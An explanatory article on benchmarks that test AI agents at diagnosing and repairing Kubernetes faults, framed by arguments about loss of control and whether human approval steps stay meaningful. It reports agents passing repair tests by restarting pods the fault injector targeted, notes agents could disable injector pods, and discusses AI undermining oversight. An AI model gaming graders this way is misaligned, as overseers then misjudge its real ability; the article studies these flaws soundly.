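# Benchmarks of AI agents' cloud and site-reliability skills as indicators of loss of control

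## Running a cloud service, and where people hold it

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the work of keeping online services available, which includes detecting, diagnosing and repairing their failures. It has long needed skilled people around the clock. AI agents, meaning AI models that can run commands, read the results and choose their next step, can now attempt much of it. Benchmarks (standard tests) such as AIOpsLab and ITBench deliberately break a practice system and score an agent on finding and repairing the fault.

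Companies care about these scores because they want to know whether an agent can cover the night shift. People who study AI risk care because AI systems themselves run on cloud infrastructure, and their need for human operators may help keep them under human control.

### What a cloud service consists of

A cloud service is a set of programs that run on many machines in data centres and answer requests over a network. In an online shop, one program serves the pages, another takes payments, a third tracks the stock, and a database stores the data that must survive a restart. Engineers pack each program into a container, a bundle of the program and the files it needs, so that it runs the same way on any machine. A big shop may have hundreds of containers on dozens of machines, and something has to assign each container to a machine.

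Kubernetes, an open-source system that many companies develop together, does this job. A group of machines it manages is called a cluster. The smallest unit it starts and stops is a pod, which its documentation defines as one or more containers with shared storage. Because Kubernetes creates and removes pods over time, programs usually don't contact each other's pods directly. They send requests to a Service, a stable address that passes traffic to whichever pods are healthy.

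Engineers do not give Kubernetes step-by-step orders. They write down the state they want, and Kubernetes keeps changing the cluster until it matches. Kubernetes' *Deployments*, a page of the official manual, uses a web server called nginx as its example. Cut down to the lines that matter here, the specification is:

```
kind: Deployment
replicas: 3
image: nginx:1.14.2
containerPort: 80
```

This configuration specifies three identical pods, each with one container that runs nginx version 1.14.2 and accepts requests on port 80. A program called a controller compares that number with the number of pods actually running. Kubernetes handles the following failures without human intervention. If a pod dies, the count drops to two, the Service stops sending it requests, and the controller creates a replacement. If only the container inside the pod crashes, Kubernetes restarts the container. If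 a whole machine fails, replacement pods start on other machines, and Kubernetes can reattach their storage there.

The automatic repairs have limits. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a restart does not fix a bug in the application, and lost storage may need separate recovery work. The repairs also cannot correct a mistake in the specification. In the documentation's example, an engineer updating nginx types the version as 1.161 instead of 1.16.1, and the first new pod gets stuck in a loop of failed downloads. The controller halts the update, which stays stuck until someone rolls the Deployment back to an earlier version. Meanwhile, the three old pods keep serving users. Kubernetes can enforce a specification, but a person or, more recently, perhaps an agent has to work out that it is wrong.

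In Kubernetes, the control plane holds the specifications and manages the cluster, while the data plane runs the programs and responds to users' requests.

### One incident, from alert to recovery

An incident is a period in which a service fails or degrades and someone has to restore it. Engineers work from telemetry, the data that a running system produces. *Building AI Agents for Autonomous Clouds* (Shetty, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists three traditional kinds: metrics, which measure the health of each component; logs, the text records that programs write as they run; and traces, which follow one request from program to program. Monitoring software uses these data to send automatic warnings, called alerts. The paper also divides an incident into four stages: detection, triage (deciding which team should handle it), diagnosis and mitigation (repair).

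*Incident Response*, a chapter in Google's SRE guidance, describes an outage of Google Kubernetes Engine in enough detail to follow all four. The service creates and hosts clusters for customers.

A prober, a program that repeatedly tries to create clusters and records whether each attempt worked, detected the problem. At 6:41 one morning, Pacific time, its failures triggered an urgent alert to Zara, the engineer on call in London. Her dashboard of live metrics showed a failure rate above 60% in two zones. She checked that customers were also failing to create clusters, and that existing clusters were fine. At 7:06 she declared an incident, which made her incident commander, the person who directs the response. A support engineer in Zurich posted a notice to customers.

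Triage and diagnosis took most of the morning. The startup logs of the new clusters showed that machines could not request the certificate they needed to join. The engineers checked the network, the available capacity and the signing process, and each seemed to work. A senior engineer in Seattle compared the timing of that day's software release with the timing of the alerts and ruled the release out. By 9:10 a dozen people were in the chat channel, but nobody had found a cause. Then a security engineer saw that the program that signs certificates was not starting, because the container image it needed appeared to be corrupt. A developer tried to download the image and found that the download failed in Europe but succeeded in the US. At 9:56 the team had a plausible cause, a bad image at DockerHub, an outside library of container images.

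They were right that the image was the problem, but wrong about where the clusters were getting it. One group started rebuilding the software so that clusters would fetch the image from somewhere else, but had to start again at 10:59 after finding a second place that used the bad address. Meanwhile, another engineer discovered that the clusters were downloading a copy stored by Google rather than using DockerHub. At 11:59 the engineer on call for that storage system deleted the corrupt copy in Europe. By 12:11 the error rate in every European zone had fallen to 0%, which confirmed the recovery. In all, 41 people joined the channel, and on-call engineers from six teams took part.

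Google's own review criticizes the order of the response. If the responders had rolled all images back to a known good version as soon as they knew roughly where the trouble was, the outage would have ended by 10. So repairs can begin before the diagnosis is complete. The DockerHub detour also shows that a diagnosis can be close enough to convince experts and still lead them to repair the wrong thing.

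A separate chapter, Google's *Managing Incidents*, adds that only the operations team should change the system during an incident. In its example, a well-meaning colleague pushes out a change without telling the engineer in charge, and the last working servers then restart and fail. When agents do the work, this rule is enforced through permissions, which set the actions a system is technically allowed to take. One agent might have permission to read logs, another to restart pods, and neither to change a database unless a person approves.

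### Loss of control, and why needing people might limit it

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. It distinguishes an active form, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from a passive one, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their control lapses. In the passive form that *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes, essential infrastructure becomes so entangled with AI that nobody can remove the AI without risking collapse, and people lose the skills they would need to take over again. Each step toward this saves time or money and seems reasonable when taken.

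Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Bengio and colleagues report that some find outcomes as bad as human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour. They say active loss of control requires an AI that is capable of undermining control, is disposed to do so, and has been deployed somewhere that gives it the opportunity. That opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach and what permissions it has. They give cloud computing platforms as an example of a critical setting. An agent that repairs live clusters needs wide access and broad permissions to do its job, so on this account it deserves attention even if it has never misbehaved.

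The case for optimism starts from the fact that AI systems run on machines that need maintenance. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), a public account of an outage, mentions that the company runs hundreds of Kubernetes clusters. Whoever operates such clusters can, in principle, slow down, isolate or switch off what runs on them.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, turns this idea into a bargaining model. People get a share x of one unit of resources, and the AI gets the rest, 1 − x. If people's share is at least x̄, the share needed to sustain the labour, institutions and infrastructure that the AI draws on, the AI produces κ units of whatever its goal is from each unit of resources. If their share is smaller, the AI produces only a fraction θ of that. So θ measures the AI's independence, from 0, where it can produce nothing without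 people, to 1, where it does not need them.

Now suppose the AI has no concern for people at all. If it keeps everything, it produces θκ. If it gives people a share x that is at least x̄, it produces κ(1 − x). Sharing gives it more only when 1 − x is greater than θ. People, for their part, need more than some share x_h to be better off than they were before AI. Both sides can gain, then, only if

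θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

The capability term κ cancels out, so in this model, with no goodwill and no threats, a more capable AI is not a problem for people until it can also manage without them. For example, if x_h is 0.3 and x̄ is 0.2 (invented numbers), a bargain that benefits both sides exists as long as the AI could reach less than 70% of its full output alone. Mohseni also includes a second source of leverage for people, the damage they could do to the AI if bargaining broke down, but assumes that this damage shrinks relative to the AI's output as capability grows.

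Mohseni assumes, rather than proves, that AI will become more independent of people, and grants that the dependence may not end if new tasks for people keep appearing. Barnett, according to Mohseni, makes the counterargument that an AI with no need of people has less reason to harm them. Mohseni names two developments that would end the dependence: AI that can do all the work people do, and robots that can handle the whole supply chain for computing. An agent that scores well at repairing Kubernetes is far from either, because operating clusters is only one of the many tasks involved.

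It may still change the kind of dependence that remains. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes as a milestone an AI population that could survive and grow indefinitely without humans, and thinks it plausible within five to ten years. In the Asterisk debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra suggests that weaker milestones may matter more for policy, such as those based on how many people a given population of AIs needs, or on whether those people need their own expertise or can simply follow the AI's directions. A technician who replaces whichever disk the agent points to is still necessary, but has little say in what happens.

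The argument at issue is that, as agents get better at operating cloud systems, organisations may hand over so much of the work that the people who approve it can no longer refuse, judge or replace what the agents do. AI systems would then still formally depend on people, but that dependence would no longer limit the risk of losing control.

### Working and nominal chokepoints

A human chokepoint is a step in running AI infrastructure that cannot proceed unless a person acts or approves. Examples are signing off a change to a live system and granting an agent new permissions. A chokepoint works if a refusal takes effect, the person can judge the request in the time available, and the organisation can keep the service running without the agents. It is nominal if the person still signs off but any of these conditions no longer holds.

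People can have the authority to change a system and still be unable to do so, even when no AI misbehaves. On 11 December 2024 OpenAI rolled out a new telemetry service that made every machine in its clusters send resource-intensive requests to the control plane, overloading it. Alerts fired at 3:13 in the afternoon and the engineers knew the cause by 3:16. They needed to remove the new service, but that required the control plane, which they could not reach. They tried to shrink the clusters, block incoming requests and add capacity at the same time. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 and the last at 7:38. Nobody questioned the engineers' right to remove the service, but for over an hour they could do little to exercise it. OpenAI afterwards promised "break-glass" access, an emergency way in that works in any circumstances.

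The Google outage shows how hard judgement can be. A dozen people, working from logs that Google later judged insufficient for diagnosis, settled after three hours on an explanation that was partly wrong. A reviewer asked to approve an agent's finished diagnosis while customers wait is in a weaker position, though they might still do well if the agent lays out its evidence and the change is easy to undo. Some requests take more time and information to review than others, so a chokepoint can work for small changes and exist in name only for large ones.

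Running the service without the agents depends on skills that fade. Google warns that proficiency in managing incidents "atrophies quickly when it's not in constant use", and recommends that teams practise by role-playing old incidents. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that extensive delegation to AI and institutional dependence on it could gradually reduce people's real influence, without any sudden disaster to set it off. It does not treat delegation as a loss of control in itself, since people may keep real decision rights and the means to replace what they have delegated. A team that gives every routine incident to agents could therefore keep a working chokepoint if its engineers still regularly ran the service by hand. It also matters how long they could do so, because a team that can cope alone for a weekend may not manage a month.

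## Test clusters with known faults: AIOpsLab and ITBench

To grade an agent's work on an incident, a tester has to know the right answer beforehand. In a real outage nobody does. Google engineers, for example, wrongly blamed DockerHub during one. With fault injection, the tester breaks a working system in a known way and hides the answer from the agent.

Two benchmarks brought this method to AI agents in early 2025, both running on live Kubernetes clusters. *AIOpsLab* (Chen, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) presents a test framework from Microsoft and three universities, and *ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025) presents one from IBM and the University of Illinois. AIOpsLab's developers first considered replaying past incidents from a company's records. The slides for their conference talk list the obstacles, including that companies keep such records private and that an agent can take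 many different actions. A recording contains only what happened after the engineers' own commands, so it can't show what would have happened after a command they never tried.

### The parts of AIOpsLab

AIOpsLab introduces faults into two applications from DeathStarBench, an open-source collection of practice cloud services. SocialNetwork consists of 28 small programs, including databases and caches, that imitate a social media site. HotelReservation recommends and books hotels.

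A workload generator then sends simulated user requests to the application, because a broken program that receives no requests may show no symptoms. Monitoring tools collect the resulting metrics, logs and traces, as they would in a company.

Chen and colleagues divide the faults that the fault injector introduces into two kinds. A functional fault has a cause that someone could find and fix, such as a wrong setting, a bug in a program's image or a database account that has lost its privileges. A symptomatic fault produces only symptoms, such as lost network traffic or a failed pod, with no underlying defect.

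A program called the orchestrator installs the application, starts the traffic, triggers the fault and gives the agent a description of the task. It then repeatedly requests the agent's next action, carries it out on the cluster and returns the output or error message. To connect a new agent, a developer only has to supply one function that receives the current state as text and returns an action. Connecting each agent in the first evaluation took between 41 and 60 lines of code.

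The agent-cloud interface defines which actions an agent may take and the form in which it receives results. Its default functions are `get_logs`, `get_metrics`, `get_traces` and `exec_shell`. An agent can use `exec_shell` to change the number of pods, reinstall a program or edit a specification, and a security filter checks each shell command before it runs. A company might have a person check the commands instead, but nobody approves an agent's actions in AIOpsLab, so its scores describe agents working alone.

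### What counts as a problem

Chen and colleagues define a problem as P = ⟨T, C, S⟩, where T is the task, C the context and S the expected solution. The context is C = ⟨E, I⟩. E is the operating environment, which consists of the application, the fault and the traffic. The agent gets no description of E. I is the information the agent gets, which includes the task instructions, the interface documentation and any telemetry it requests.

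There are four kinds of task, which follow the stages of an incident:

- Detection: answer yes or no to whether the system has a fault.
- Localization: name the faulty component, usually a service or a pod.
- Root-cause analysis: name the layer of the system that the fault affects and the type of fault, such as a misconfiguration.
- Mitigation: repair the system.

The benchmark has 48 problems. Seven functional faults, some of them injected into more than one place, produce 11 different broken systems. Each is used for all four tasks, which makes 44 problems. The other four come from two symptomatic faults, which are used only for detection and localization because they have no underlying cause to analyse or fix. The developers also included two cases with no injected fault, which are not counted in the 48.

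### One fault, from injection to grade

One of the functional faults is a wrong target port. A Kubernetes Service passes requests to a numbered port on the pods behind it. If the Service's specification gives the wrong number, the pods keep running, but requests arrive at a port where no program is listening.

Chen and colleagues use this fault to show how a localization problem works. The orchestrator installs SocialNetwork, and the injector changes the target port of `user-service`. The workload generator then sends 100 requests per second to the site's front page for ten seconds. Some requests fail, and traces and logs often record the failures in components that depend on `user-service` rather than in `user-service` itself.

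To investigate, the agent might read logs, follow a failed request through the traces, and compare the port in the Service's specification with the one the program uses. In one SocialNetwork run, an agent asked for the logs of a nonexistent service called "Social Network". It received an error, listed the real services and carried on.

Finally, the agent submits a name. The grading program passes it only if it exactly matches the stored answer, `user-service`. The program also records how long the agent took.

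AIOpsLab grades the same fault differently depending on the task. For root-cause analysis, it checks the agent's choices of layer and fault type separately. For mitigation, there may be several good repairs, so it checks the state of the whole system, for instance whether all services are running. It checks more than the component that the injector broke because an agent may damage something else during the repair.

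The same agent can pass one of these graders and fail another. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested a system of four cooperating agents on three versions of the target-port fault. Running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, the system named the right component every time and repaired all three faults, in two to four minutes each. However, it got only two of the six root-cause answers right. It may have fixed the port without understanding what kind of mistake it was, but the labels may also be the problem. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, reports that agents often give a correct diagnosis and fail because their wording doesn't match a predefined label, and that the labels can overlap.

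### What the first agents could do

Chen and colleagues tested four agents. Two were the OpenAI models GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, with little more than command-line access. The third used ReAct, a method in which a model alternates written reasoning with actions. The fourth was based on Flash, a Microsoft agent built for recurring incidents. Flash's code was not public, so the researchers wrote a simplified version. The table gives the share of correct answers.

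| Agent | Detection | Localization | Root-cause analysis | Mitigation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo with shell | 23% | 31% | 9% | 0% | 15% |
| GPT-4-turbo with shell | 69% | 62% | 41% | 27% | 49% |
| ReAct | 77% | 69% | 45% | 36% | 56% |
| Flash | 100% | 62% | 36% | 55% | 59% |

In the localization column, an answer counts as correct if the right component is among the agent's top three suspects. If only the first suspect counts, ReAct drops to 54% and Flash to 46%. The researchers also ran three older algorithms that search telemetry for anomalies without a language model, and none scored above 15.4% on detection or localization.

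Flash's 100% on detection is almost no evidence that it can detect faults, because all 13 detection problems contained one and a program that always answered "yes" would have scored the same. On the two cases without a fault, only GPT-4-turbo recognised that the system was normal. The others, including Flash, mistook ordinary traffic for a problem. The same error appeared on a later set of 32 detection problems, where STRATUS with GPT-4o got 29 right and missed only the three with no fault.

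In the mitigation tests, Flash repaired 6 of the 11 systems, though it got only 36% of the root-cause answers right. As in the Google outage, a repair can come before a complete diagnosis. A successful repair is therefore weak evidence that the agent could explain to a supervisor what was wrong.

Many failures had mundane causes. GPT-3.5-turbo kept sending badly formed commands and apologising for them, in one case 14 times in 20 steps. Other agents printed whole files of metrics or traces, which filled the model's limited context window with numbers. Extra steps helped ReAct and Flash only up to a point. Chen and colleagues contrast this with programming, where error checkers and test cases keep showing an agent what to fix next. They say a half-repaired cluster gives much vaguer feedback.

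### ITBench: reliability, compliance and cost

Jha and colleagues designed ITBench to cover more of what an IT department does. Its first version had 94 test cases, called scenarios, in three areas: 42 for site reliability, 50 for compliance and security, and 2 for managing costs.

The reliability scenarios imitate incidents IBM had seen in its own products, such as a cache that grows until it uses up the memory, a wrong container image, and requests altered in transit between services. The application is the Astronomy Shop, a demonstration online store. Each of the 21 faults appears twice, once with traces and once without. A scenario starts with an alert such as "high error rate", and the agent has to diagnose the fault and then repair it. A diagnosis passes if it identifies the cause in the stored answer. A repair passes if the alert clears, a criterion that later caused problems.

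In the compliance area, the agent gets a written security rule, such as that as few containers as possible should share their host machine's network. It has to write code that collects evidence from the system and checks it against the rule. The benchmark randomly misconfigures some systems, and the agent's check has to catch the violations and confirm that the other systems comply.

The two cost scenarios concern alerts about rising spending. In one, the alert threshold is too low and produces false alarms. In the other, the autoscaling settings are wrong, so Kubernetes runs more pods than it needs.

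Jha and colleagues describe the agent's position with a standard model from decision theory, the partially observed Markov decision process. The cluster's state at step t depends on its previous state and the agent's last action:

s_t = g(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

The agent receives only an observation of the state, o_t = h(s_t), and picks its next action from all its observations and actions so far. It can fail because it reasons badly from good observations or because h leaves out information it needs. The scenarios without traces test for missing information. In those scenarios, GPT-4o diagnosed only 9.5% of incidents and repaired 2.9%.

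Across all 42 reliability scenarios, with ten attempts at each, GPT-4o diagnosed 13.8% and repaired 11.4%. Neither Meta's Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) nor IBM's Granite 3.1 (8 billion) scored above 4% on either task. GPT-4o repaired 21% of the easy scenarios, 12% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. Results also varied between attempts by the same agent at the same fault, with six successes out of ten on one scenario and one out of ten on another. Jha and colleagues attribute this to small changes in live telemetry, which alter the text the model generates. A company deciding whether an agent can cover the night shift would care about this variation as much as the average.

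GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o, did best on the compliance scenarios with 25.2%, just ahead of GPT-4o at 24.7%. The best of the larger models from Meta and Mistral scored about half as high. On the cost scenarios, GPT-4o diagnosed 33% of cases, but no model repaired any.

### Why the two versions have different scores

In July 2025 Jha and colleagues published a conference version with 102 scenarios and new headline figures.

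| | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 94 | 102 |
| Site reliability | 13.8% | 11.4% |
| Compliance and security | 25.2% | 25.2% |
| Cost management | 0% | 25.8% |

The headline reliability figure in the table changed from a diagnosis rate to a repair rate, so its fall from 13.8% to 11.4% does not mean that agents got worse. The 13.8% was GPT-4o's rate for diagnosis, although the first paper's summary described it as the share of scenarios that agents "resolve". The slides for the *ITBench* conference talk label the 11.4% as failure mitigation, and it equals the repair rate already in the February paper. The large improvement on cost that the table seems to show is not real either.

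The slides still list 42 reliability and 50 compliance scenarios, which leaves ten for cost management, up from two. The rise from 0% to 25.8% doesn't show that agents improved, because the two figures cover different tasks. The old figure covered only repairs, while the new one covers cost analysis and optimisation. The new one also leaves out a group of scenarios about spotting unusual spending, on which agents got an F1 score of 0.35. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that the agent flags, and a perfect score is 1.

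All these results are out of date, since GPT-4-turbo dates from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024, and much stronger agents have replaced them. In 2026, Clark and colleagues moved 34 problems from AIOpsLab and ITBench into their own benchmark. On a system without extra disturbances, Anthropic's Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 repaired 72% of them, and STRATUS with the same model repaired 83%.

ITBench's public repository lists a tool to capture and replay incident data among its plans for August 2025 (ITBench, 2025), reviving an idea that AIOpsLab's developers had dropped. A later test, ITBench-AA, covers only diagnosis. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, reported a best score of 47% on it in May 2026, and the company's later leaderboard has a top score of 56.2%.

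The harness (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it in a loop) also affects the score. On 13 mitigation problems from AIOpsLab, a reference agent with GPT-4o solved 46%, while STRATUS, with the same model, solved 69%. STRATUS tested its own repairs, undid the failed ones and tried again, up to nine times. When its developers removed retries, the rate fell to 15%. Low scores in 2025 therefore reflected the limits of early harnesses as well as those of the models.

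### Faults that lived in the testing software

Later researchers found that both benchmarks could reward the wrong behaviour. One weakness was that the fault injectors ran as pods in the test cluster. Clark and colleagues point out that an agent could list the pods, find an injector and disable it. This would remove the cause of the fault, but the skill would not carry over to real incidents, which aren't caused by fault injectors. SREGym uses a proxy to hide its fault-injection machinery from the agent.

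A related weakness comes from tools such as Chaos Mesh, which engineers use to test how well a system copes with failures. These tools inject symptoms, such as killed pods, dropped network traffic or slowed processors, which last for as long as the tool keeps causing them. The only real repair is to stop the tool. Diagnosis has the same problem, because the root cause of lost traffic is the test itself rather than a bad cable or a wrong setting, as it might be in a real network.

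AIOpsLab's developers recognized part of this problem, so they kept symptomatic faults out of root-cause analysis and mitigation. Other benchmarks were less careful. By Clark and colleagues' count, 6 of ITBench's 36 reliability scenarios at the time relied on Chaos Mesh, and another benchmark, MicroRemed, took all its faults from it. SREGym instead injects defects, so each problem contains something an agent can find and fix. It changes Kubernetes settings directly, makes the operating system return errors when a program makes a request, or has the software that manages an application carry out a wrong operation.

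### When a restart counts as a repair

The most instructive flaw is that an agent can pass problems by restarting failing pods one at a time, as STRATUS did on eight problems from ITBench. Chen and colleagues found this by reading through what STRATUS had done. They had run it with GPT-4o on 18 mitigation problems, and it solved nine, or 50%. ITBench's own agent had solved about 9% with the same model.

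The trick worked because ITBench's fault injector acted on a particular pod. When the agent deleted that pod, Kubernetes created a replacement from its specification, which the injector did not identify as its target. The fault was gone, the alert cleared and ITBench recorded a successful repair. Excluding those eight problems leaves one success out of ten.

Restarting a service can be a reasonable fix. Chen and colleagues note that a mitigation may not need the root cause, and that engineers do fix faulty software by rebooting it. But the recovery here depended on an accident of the test. Restarting pods would not fix AIOpsLab's wrong target port, because the mistake is in the Service's specification and the new pods would receive no more requests than the old ones did. Chen and colleagues say the same of persistent faults in general, including misconfigurations and hardware defects. A score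 that rests on restarts is therefore not good evidence of how well an agent handles such faults.

Another of their experiments supports this reading. When the researchers removed STRATUS's ability to undo failed repairs but left it free to retry, its success rate on AIOpsLab fell from 69% to 23%, because each failed attempt tended to leave the system in a worse state. On ITBench, STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems with or without the ability to undo. It had little need to undo anything there, because pod restarts do little harm and it could spot and fix many of its other mistakes on the next attempt. Chen and colleagues add that this kind of grading could miss some side effects, such as a bad setting that slows a service without triggering an alert.

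A person who has a few minutes to approve a repair, and sees only that the alert has cleared, has about as much information as ITBench's grader had and would have passed the same eight repairs. Asking what the agent changed would help, and so would waiting to see whether the fault returns.

Healthy-looking pods, like a quiet alert, don't prove that a fault is fixed. In one AIOpsLab problem, a service starts the wrong program inside its container. After STRATUS's first attempt at a fix, all the pods looked normal, but 115 of 117 test requests failed. STRATUS then found the wrong program and corrected the specification, and all 120 requests in the next test succeeded. It caught the remaining fault because it stops only when its checks of alerts, pod health and user requests all pass. SREGym's graders also inspect the live system rather than its alerts, including the share of user requests that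 succeed, and each problem has a check written for its own fault.

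## Scoring a diagnosis from recorded incidents

STRATUS could test its own repairs because it worked on a running cluster. A test of diagnosis alone doesn't need one, because reading a log doesn't change the system. Testers can save the telemetry from an incident, give the agent the files and ask for the cause. AIOpsLab's developers rejected recordings because a recording can't show the effect of a command nobody ran during the incident, but that matters much less when the agent only has to read the data.

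OpenRCA, a benchmark from early 2025, tests whether agents can diagnose recorded failures. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) describes it as 335 real failures with 68 gigabytes of logs, metrics and traces. The agent has to give the time, component and reason for each failure. In the first results, the best model solved about 11% of them, even with an agent built for the task. According to *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026), the benchmark tells the agent which period to search and how many root causes it contains. An engineer on call would often lack this information.

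### ITBench-AA and its score

Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) applies the same idea to Kubernetes, using IBM's ITBench data. It has 59 tasks, 40 public and 19 private. The private ones are less likely to have appeared in a model's training data. Each task provides a saved snapshot of an incident's alerts, events, traces, metrics, logs and map of services. The agent searches these files with shell commands for up to 100 turns, then submits a list of the Kubernetes objects that caused the incident. Every model uses the same harness, Stirrup, and attempts each task three times.

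In one public task, users get errors from the front end of an online shop. The alerts show when the trouble began, and the traces and logs narrow it to traffic going to the front end. The saved specifications include a network policy (a rule about which traffic may reach a pod) that blocks this traffic. The right answer is `otel-demo/NetworkPolicy/frontend-block-all-ports`. The name nearly gives away the fault, which would be unlikely in a real outage.

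The scoring rule is called average precision at full recall. If the agent misses any true cause, it scores 0 for that attempt. If it finds them all, its score is

true causes named ÷ all objects named

If an incident has two true causes, an agent that names both and nothing else scores 1. An agent that names both plus an object that was not a cause scores 2/3, and one that names only one of the two causes scores 0. The headline figure is the average over all 59 tasks and three attempts.

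Very different agents can therefore score 47%. One might give a perfect answer in 47% of attempts and fail the rest. Another, on tasks with a single cause, might find the cause 94% of the time but add one wrong suspect each time. An engineer would much prefer the second agent, since checking two suspects is quick. The scoring rule makes sense where a wrong suspect would lead to a wrong repair, but the score doesn't show how often the true cause was on the list.

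In May 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score, 47%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 46% and Qwen3.7 Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, at 42%. Opus was also the most expensive model, at $5.38 per task. Google's Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, scored 37% at $0.14.

By late November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol first with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5%. The newer GPT-6 Astra was not among the top three, although it took the fewest turns of any model on the leaderboard, 12.9 per task. A gain of nine points in six months is slow by the standards of 2026. This may be partly because the remaining incidents are hard and partly because the answer key and scoring rule mark some useful answers as wrong.

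### Why longer investigations did not score better

In the May results, GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns per task and scored 46%, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%. Artificial Analysis and IBM attribute this to false positives. Models that kept investigating tended to find the real cause and then also name other objects as causes, such as a service that failed at the same time or the Chaos Mesh controller that had injected the fault.

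The second kind of addition is hard to call a mistake, because a tool like Chaos Mesh is the root cause of the symptoms it produces. The agent loses points because the answer key doesn't trace the cause back as far as the tool. Testers can avoid this by removing evidence of the tool from the recording. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), which compares diagnosis agents on several sets of recorded incidents, removed the injection tools' objects, traces, logs and events before any agent saw the data.

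False positives cannot fully explain the pattern, because it also appears when the agent is allowed to name only one service. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied 5,000 diagnosis runs, in which ten combinations of model and harness each attempted the same 500 recorded incidents. With Anthropic's Claude Code as the harness and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-plus as the model, successful runs took 51 rounds on average and failed ones 63. In the failed runs, the agent moved on to unrelated services or repeated shallow queries. The extra rounds didn't necessarily cause the failures, since a difficult incident would produce both.

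Stopping early has its own cost, as a benchmark that records what evidence the agent collected makes clear.

### Whether the agent had the evidence

*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains 754 recorded faults of 57 types. The team injected each fault into a real four-node Kubernetes cluster running one of two practice applications, OnlineBoutique with 11 services or TrainTicket with 41. A checking program then confirmed that the fault had taken effect, because Kubernetes sometimes compensates for one. If the team makes a machine refuse new pods, for example, Kubernetes may start them on another machine. Of 800 planned faults, the team rejected 46 that produced no stable symptoms.

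They then ran 12 diagnostic tools on the broken cluster with every sensible input and saved the replies, an average of 599 per case for OnlineBoutique and 1,708 for TrainTicket. During the test, the agent calls the tools as it would on a live system and receives the saved replies. It then picks a component and a fault type from lists of allowed answers, and must get both right.

Wang and colleagues also wrote down, for each case, which facts prove the diagnosis. One case involves a Service called `currencyservice`. A Service decides which pods get its traffic by their labels, and someone has changed this one to require the label `env=production`, which its pods don't have. The proof has four possible pieces:

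- M1: the Service has no pods to send traffic to.
- M2: the Service requires `env=production`.
- M3: the pods lack that label.
- M4: the application's configuration file, which shows both the requirement and the labels.

The evidence is complete if the agent has seen

M1 and (M4 or (M2 and M3))

The agent may collect M2 and M3 in either order and with different tools. An agent that sees M1 and M2 but never checks the pods' labels scores 0.75 on milestone coverage, which gives partial credit. It fails evidence closure, a stricter test that requires the full proof. It may still submit the right answer, as several agents did on similar cases.

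The table shows accuracy and evidence closure for five of the eleven models, each limited to 20 steps. Most of the five are far behind the best models of late 2026, so the gap between accuracy and evidence closure is more informative than the scores themselves.

| Model | OnlineBoutique: accuracy | OnlineBoutique: closure | TrainTicket: accuracy | TrainTicket: closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
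| GLM-5.1 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

GPT-5 gave a correct diagnosis without complete evidence in 33.1% of the OnlineBoutique cases, which is about half of its correct answers there. It took fewer than six steps per case. The much smaller Qwen3-14B collected complete evidence but still gave the wrong answer in 21.7% of cases.

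Wang and colleagues checked whether closure scores were low because the answer key left out valid ways of proving the cause. They read 100 runs, from three models, that had the right answer but a proof scored as incomplete. Only 5 had proved the cause by a valid route that the key had missed. In 73, the agent saw a telling error message and stopped without looking at the setting or resource behind it. In the other 22, the evidence still fitted more than one fault, so the agent was guessing.

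How much this matters depends on the repair. An experienced engineer also recognises faults from a single log line, and a rollback can work before anyone knows the cause. A targeted repair needs more information. In one TrainTicket case, the agent correctly reported that a program was trying to reach its database on the wrong port, 34001, and confirmed that the connection failed, but it never looked up the port the database was using, 3306. A guess would probably have worked because 3306 is the usual port for that kind of database, but it would have failed if the database had used a different one.

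In another case, the response time of a product catalogue rose from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds. The agent correctly blamed a deliberate delay in the code, which contained a three-second pause. However, it had never opened the code, and an overloaded machine could have caused similar symptoms. Someone asked to approve a code change on this basis would have to find the evidence themselves or trust the agent.

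The harness partly explains the missing evidence. With GLM-5.1 as the model and a larger allowance of 50 tool calls, a simple loop of reasoning and action reached an accuracy of 0.55 and a closure of 0.38 on TrainTicket. With OpenAI's Codex harness, the same model reached 0.67 and 0.81 but used about 60% more tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). An organisation can apparently get much more evidence with its diagnoses by changing the harness, without waiting for a better model.

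Closure covers what the agent saw but not how the agent interpreted it. The agent's own explanation is not a reliable guide to that interpretation. *DataTrace* (2026), a similar benchmark for faults in data pipelines, cites research showing that a model's stated reasoning often differs from what produced its answer. A reviewer is therefore safer checking the tool replies than relying on the agent's account of them.

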